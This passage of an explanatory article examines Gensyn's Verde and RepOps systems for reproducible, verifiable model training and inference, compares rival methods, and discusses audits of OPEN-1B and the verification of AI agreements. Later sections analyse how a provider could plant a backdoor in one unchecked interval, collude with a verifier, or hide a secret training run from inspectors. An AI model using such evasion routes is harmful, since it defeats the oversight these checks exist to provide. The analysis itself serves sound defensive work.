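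Gensyn announced in April 2026 that REE version 0.2.0 had cut the overhead of reproducible inference to a third, and it now describes the reproducible mode as "slightly slower" than the others. It gives no timings with either statement, so it is unclear how far the overhead has fallen from the 98% measured for Llama 8B in 2025.

### Other ways to get the same bits

RepOps is most closely related to *RepDL*, Microsoft's open-source library for reproducible training and inference. Arun and colleagues credit RepDL as the first open-source library to control the order of floating-point operations and say they extended its approach to modern language models. RepOps is proprietary, so it is harder for outsiders to look for bugs that could affect every provider at once.

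Srivastava, Arora and Boneh took a different approach in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The provider calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the results to 32 bits, which normally removes the small differences between machines. Two machines may still round differently when a result falls almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers. In such cases the provider records which way it rounded, and anyone repeating the work rounds the same way.

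This slowed training of GPT-2, an older language model, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The records took up 18 megabytes per step, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits. They also argue that RepOps makes up for its greater overhead by supporting faster, lower-precision formats. But the 12-fold gap in bf16 suggests that RepOps has gained little from them so far.

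*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by running a model entirely in whole numbers. ARM and x86 processors produced the same hash of a language model's output scores. Converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly. In an image-recognition test, the scores differed from the floating-point version's by up to 0.049, although both versions selected the same pixels. The method covers only inference.

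Other researchers leave the provider's software unchanged and have the verifier simulate the provider's GPU. Badash and colleagues feed Tensor Cores carefully chosen numbers to reveal how they add. For example, they put huge numbers that cancel in some positions and tiny numbers in the rest. If the chip adds the huge numbers separately, they cancel without affecting the result. Otherwise, the sum loses some of the tiny ones. From the results, the team wrote a simulator that matched the GPU on all 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix multiplications.

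The simulator took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, a job that an H100 can do in less than a millisecond. So far the simulator covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues leave its use in a complete model to future work.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further for inference by emulating Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on an ordinary processor. On a text of 4,000 tokens, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values from the GPU for one attention block. The provider has to report its hardware, software and batch sizes, but doesn't have to slow down. The emulator doesn't cover training, partly because some backward-pass kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order.

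| Method | Slows the provider down? | Covers training? |
|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Yes | Yes |
| *RepDL* | Yes | Yes |
| Srivastava, Arora and Boneh | Yes, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for GPT-2 | Yes |
| Badash and colleagues | No | Only its matrix multiplications |
| Cankaya | No | No |

Emulation suits an auditor who checks samples of one provider's work. It would be harder to use with Verde, because the two providers' results have to match before any referee is involved. The providers would need the same GPU model and software, or one would have to emulate the other's GPU for the entire job, which is far too slow at 50 seconds per multiplication. If they did have identical equipment, both could train at full speed, and the referee could use an emulator to repeat the disputed matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor in under a minute.

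## What has been built on Verde, and what can it establish about a training run?

Gensyn uses Verde's dispute protocol in Judge, a service for evaluating AI models. Gensyn's later releases use RepOps, but the company describes no dispute protocol for them. Anyone who doubts a result from these releases checks it by repeating the work and comparing the two results bit for bit.

### Judge, REE and Delphi

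Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another. If the grader is a commercial model, its owner can update it without notice, and nobody can then reproduce the old grades. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes an alternative in which several providers run the same grading model. If their results differ, Verde finds the operator in the computation on which they disagree.

Judge also has to connect the ONNX graph in which the client specifies the model to the PyTorch version that the providers run. One ONNX operator can become several in PyTorch. For example, Gensyn's compiler can turn the Gemm operator into a transposition, a multiplication and an addition. It labels all three with the original operator's number and merges them again only if the labels match. These labels let the referee trace a disputed PyTorch operation back to the client's graph.

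Gensyn first demonstrated Judge in a betting game. Models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence was revealed piece by piece, and Judge decided the outcome. Correct bets paid more if they were made early. The models came from RL Swarm, Gensyn's software for training models jointly over the internet. According to Gensyn's documentation, no official swarms are running. Gensyn says Verde is deployed in Judge but reports no disputes, so it's unclear how the protocol performs when a provider cheats.

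REE, which Gensyn released in March 2026, handles only inference. Each run returns the generated text and a receipt that ties the text to the model, prompt and settings. *Introducing REE* distinguishes two ways to check a receipt. Validating it means checking that it is consistent and that nobody has altered it. Verifying it means running the whole job again on other hardware and getting the same text. Only verification tests whether the model produced the text.

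No referee takes part, so if the second run gives a different text, the two parties know that they disagree but not who is at fault. Ordinary software changes can also cause a mismatch. Gensyn warns that version 0.8.0 may not reproduce some receipts from earlier versions. If the model used outside tools, such as a web search, the application must have recorded exactly what they returned.

Ortega and colleagues also caution that a receipt is "not a lie detector", since it doesn't establish that the prompt was truthful or that the benchmark was well designed. It doesn't show how many runs somebody made, either. A company could run a benchmark with 50 seeds and publish only the receipt for the best score, and that receipt would pass verification.

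Delphi, Gensyn's platform for prediction markets, opened on 22 April 2026, according to the company's home page, *machines that predict the future*. Traders bet on future events, and an AI model settles each market. If the model runs in REE, a trader who suspects tampering can repeat the settlement. But this doesn't help a trader who thinks the model misjudged the event, because an exact replay repeats the mistake. In Gensyn's July 2026 research on AI oracles, which report real-world outcomes to a blockchain, a vote settles disputed outcomes.

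### OPEN-1B and OPEN-8B

OPEN-1B is the largest test of RepOps so far. Gensyn introduces the model on its *News* page as "the first model you don't have to trust". Donaghy and colleagues call it "fully auditable", which is a weaker claim than saying it has been audited.

Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens from four public collections. About two-thirds of the data was general web pages, and the rest was educational pages, program code, and mathematical and scientific text. Gensyn used the 48 H100s, which it rented from Google, for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. Donaghy and colleagues give no price, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour the run would have cost about $100,000.

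Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. To check a step, an auditor loads the state before it, replays the step on a single ordinary computer and compares the resulting hash with Gensyn's.

At the speed RepOps reached in Gensyn's eight-GPU benchmark, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. An auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints must also replay the steps leading up to it. Gensyn's answer is to divide the work among volunteers. The 80,957 steps form 810 stretches between checkpoints, so 810 people with an H100 each could cover the run, and most would finish in about a day. Laptops would take much longer.

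Gensyn illustrates its announcement with a time-lapse of an audit, but Donaghy and colleagues name no auditors and don't report how many steps anyone has checked. They describe one internal test. After engineering problems forced several restarts from earlier checkpoints, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes. This is useful evidence that the cluster could reproduce its own work, but it doesn't replace a check by outsiders on different machines.

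Coverage matters because a single unchecked stretch can hide tampering. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, points out that later steps may be computed correctly from weights that were already corrupted. Even if auditors confirmed 809 of OPEN-1B's 810 stretches, Gensyn could have inserted a backdoor in the remaining one.

OPEN-1B had one trainer and no referee, so a Verde dispute could not arise during the run. If an auditor reported a mismatch now, others could check it by replaying the same step. A referee without enough computing power to replay the step would have trouble using Verde's search, because the hashes don't commit Gensyn to one account of what happened inside the step. They cover each step's data, weights, optimizer state and gradients, but not every operator's inputs and outputs. The original run and any audit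 both depend on RepOps, so a bug in it could affect both in the same way.

Making the training reproducible limited how much of it Gensyn could do. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 points on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens.

By autumn 2026 Gensyn was training OPEN-8B, a successor to OPEN-1B that it intends to put to practical use. If the name refers to 8 billion parameters and Gensyn keeps the same number formats, the weights and optimizer state will take about 80 gigabytes, compared with 16 for OPEN-1B. Far fewer volunteers own a machine that could replay a training step for a model that large.

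### Checking without a full second run

Verde normally requires at least two complete runs. Gensyn has proposed one way to reduce this for inference and another for training.

A language model needs 500 forward passes to write a 500-token reply, because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier already has the whole reply and can feed it in at once. Causal masking stops the model from looking ahead, so a single pass gives its prediction at every position. The verifier compares these predictions with the tokens in the reply. If the provider sampled tokens at random, the verifier repeats the draws from the same seed.

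The pass still covers all 500 tokens, so the saving comes mainly from processing them in parallel. RepOps must also give the same bits whether the tokens are processed together or one at a time. Otherwise, when two tokens are nearly tied, the provider and an honest verifier could choose different ones. Gensyn gives no timings for this check.

For training, one provider does the whole job and commits to checkpoints during the run. A blockchain then picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second provider re-runs only that interval. With 20 intervals, the total computation falls from two full runs to 1.05. At the 6.8-fold slowdown that Gensyn measured for int8 on eight GPUs, a client would pay for the equivalent of about 7.1 ordinary runs instead of 13.6.

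The disadvantage is a much lower chance of catching a cheat. If the provider corrupted one interval out of 20, the check will find it only 5% of the time. Gensyn therefore relies on a penalty. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a penalty P if the check exposes it. Cheating loses money on average only if

(1/20) × P > (19/20) × G, or P > 19 × G.

A deposit equal to the full cost of the computing would be enough to make skipping work unprofitable, on average, for a lazy provider. Suppose the job costs $20,000 in computing, or $1,000 per interval. Skipping one interval saves $1,000, so the penalty must exceed $19,000 to deter it. Skipping ten saves $10,000 but raises the chance of detection to 50%, so a penalty above $10,000 is enough.

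A backdoor is different because its value doesn't depend on the price of the job. Donaghy and colleagues note that an attacker can plant one with only a few data points, which would easily fit into one interval. If the backdoor were worth $1 million to the attacker, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million on a $20,000 job, and few honest providers could deposit that much. An intelligence agency might accept even that risk, especially if it worked through a shell company with nothing to lose but the deposit.

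Dividing the run more finely doesn't solve this. Xia and colleagues calculate the odds for an auditor who checks 10 random steps out of 200:

| Bad steps among the 200 | Chance that the auditor picks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 40.9% |

Random checks therefore work best against widespread cheating. A client would have to check 19 out of 20 intervals to have a 95% chance of finding a single corrupted one. At that point it might as well pay for a full second run, which would expose the backdoor with certainty if one of the providers is honest.

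The sampled check resembles proof-of-learning, which chooses segments predictably and accepts near matches. Gensyn's scheme removes both weaknesses by having the provider commit to its checkpoints before anyone knows which interval the blockchain will pick, and by requiring the hashes to match exactly.

Purely random sampling ignores clues about which steps were altered. ReplayAudit tries to use these clues safely by drawing some of its samples from steps with unusual changes in the loss or weights and the rest from the whole run. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps at which Xia and colleagues had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 at which they had skipped an update. In two tests of altered learning rates on a smaller model, this approach cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When skipped updates fell outside the unusual group, the audit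 took 38% longer than plain random sampling. The provider also reports the figures used to identify unusual steps, so a careful attacker could make the clues worthless.

Sampling also requires trusting the verifier who re-runs the interval. If the verifier falsely accuses the provider, Verde's usual search can expose the false claim. But a verifier secretly working with the provider can approve an incorrect interval. Xia and colleagues exclude this kind of collusion from their analysis.

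### What a passed check shows

When a full check passes and Verde's assumptions hold, the client knows that the declared program, run on the declared data from the declared starting weights, produces exactly the weights it received. A sampled check establishes this only for the chosen interval.

This rules out several things that are otherwise very hard to detect, such as secret extra data, skipped steps and weights copied from another model. It doesn't show that the declared data were clean. OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and Gensyn applied only a few simple filters of its own. If somebody had planted poisoned pages in one of the public collections, every replay would include them and every hash would still match. The audit by Xia and colleagues likewise doesn't cover harmful data that the provider has declared.

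Realistically, an audit helps people trace a problem after they find it. If researchers discover a backdoor in OPEN-1B, they can search the exact training data for its source and replay the steps in which the model learned it. Donaghy and colleagues go further and argue that an audit lets people be certain which biases a model may contain. That seems too strong, because nobody can read 332 million documents or reliably predict what a model will learn from them.

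A faithful run can still produce a dangerous model. Verde doesn't test how the model behaves, so a client would need separate safety evaluations.

Finally, a passed check on one run provides no evidence about other runs. OPEN-1B is a harmless example. Donaghy and colleagues describe an earlier run whose gradients began to grow after about 116 billion tokens, which led them to change the design. The released run's hashes don't record that attempt, and outsiders know about it only because Gensyn chose to report it. A developer could also train the audited weights further in private and offer the altered model to the public. Users who can't download the weights would need a check on inference, such as FlashProve, to detect the change.

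### Could Verde help to verify an AI agreement?

Suppose two governments, or two AI companies, agree to limit how they train their most powerful models, and each wants evidence that the other is complying. Gensyn designed Verde for a client who supplies the job and can show it to everyone involved, but in this case the party being inspected designs the job and wants to keep it secret.

The developer could still use Verde's commitments. It could hash its data, code and checkpoints during training and give the other side only the hashes, so that the developer could not rewrite the history later. But an inspector needs the actual weights and data to replay a step. OPEN-1B publishes everything, but a leading AI company would be very unlikely to do so. One option is to replay the step on a sealed computer that reports only whether the hashes match. The developer would have to trust that computer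 not to leak its secrets, and the inspector would have to trust it not to approve a false result. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for such a machine, but they are still far too slow for a full training run of a large model.

There would also be no independent second provider. A developer could run the job twice, but a match would prove nothing because the developer would control both runs. The inspector would have to act as the second provider for a random sample of steps, much as in Gensyn's partial re-execution. A low detection rate per step might be more acceptable here than in a computing market if the forbidden training took thousands of steps, but it would be of little use against a violation that took only one.

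Verde's search could be useful if the inspector and the developer disagreed about a replay. The developer would have a motive to hide a violation, and the inspector would have a motive to invent one. They could use the search to narrow the dispute to a single operator, then show a neutral referee only that operator's inputs. The referee would still see some of the secret weights, but far less than the complete model.

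Scale is a more serious obstacle for RepOps than for the rest of the protocol. If the 12-fold slowdown that Gensyn measured in bf16 applied to a run on 10,000 GPUs, the developer would need about 120,000 to finish in the same time. Companies racing to build better models would probably refuse to use RepOps under those conditions.

Verification methods that avoid this slowdown are therefore more promising for agreements. Cankaya's results suggest that a developer could run inference at full speed while recording its hardware and software settings, and the inspector could later replay samples on matching equipment or an emulator. If this also worked for training, the inspector could repeat a step that took 30 seconds on 10,000 GPUs in about 83 GPU-hours, or a little over an hour on 64 GPUs. Developers would first have to replace the backward-pass kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable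 order.

None of these methods would find a training run on computers that the developer hasn't declared. Even on declared computers, matching hashes don't prove that the GPUs did nothing else. OPEN-1B used about 5% of its GPUs' theoretical computing power, so a developer who found a faster way to produce the same bits could finish early and use the remaining time for a secret run. Inspectors would need sales records, power-use data and site visits to learn how many chips each side owns, where the chips are and how busy they have been.
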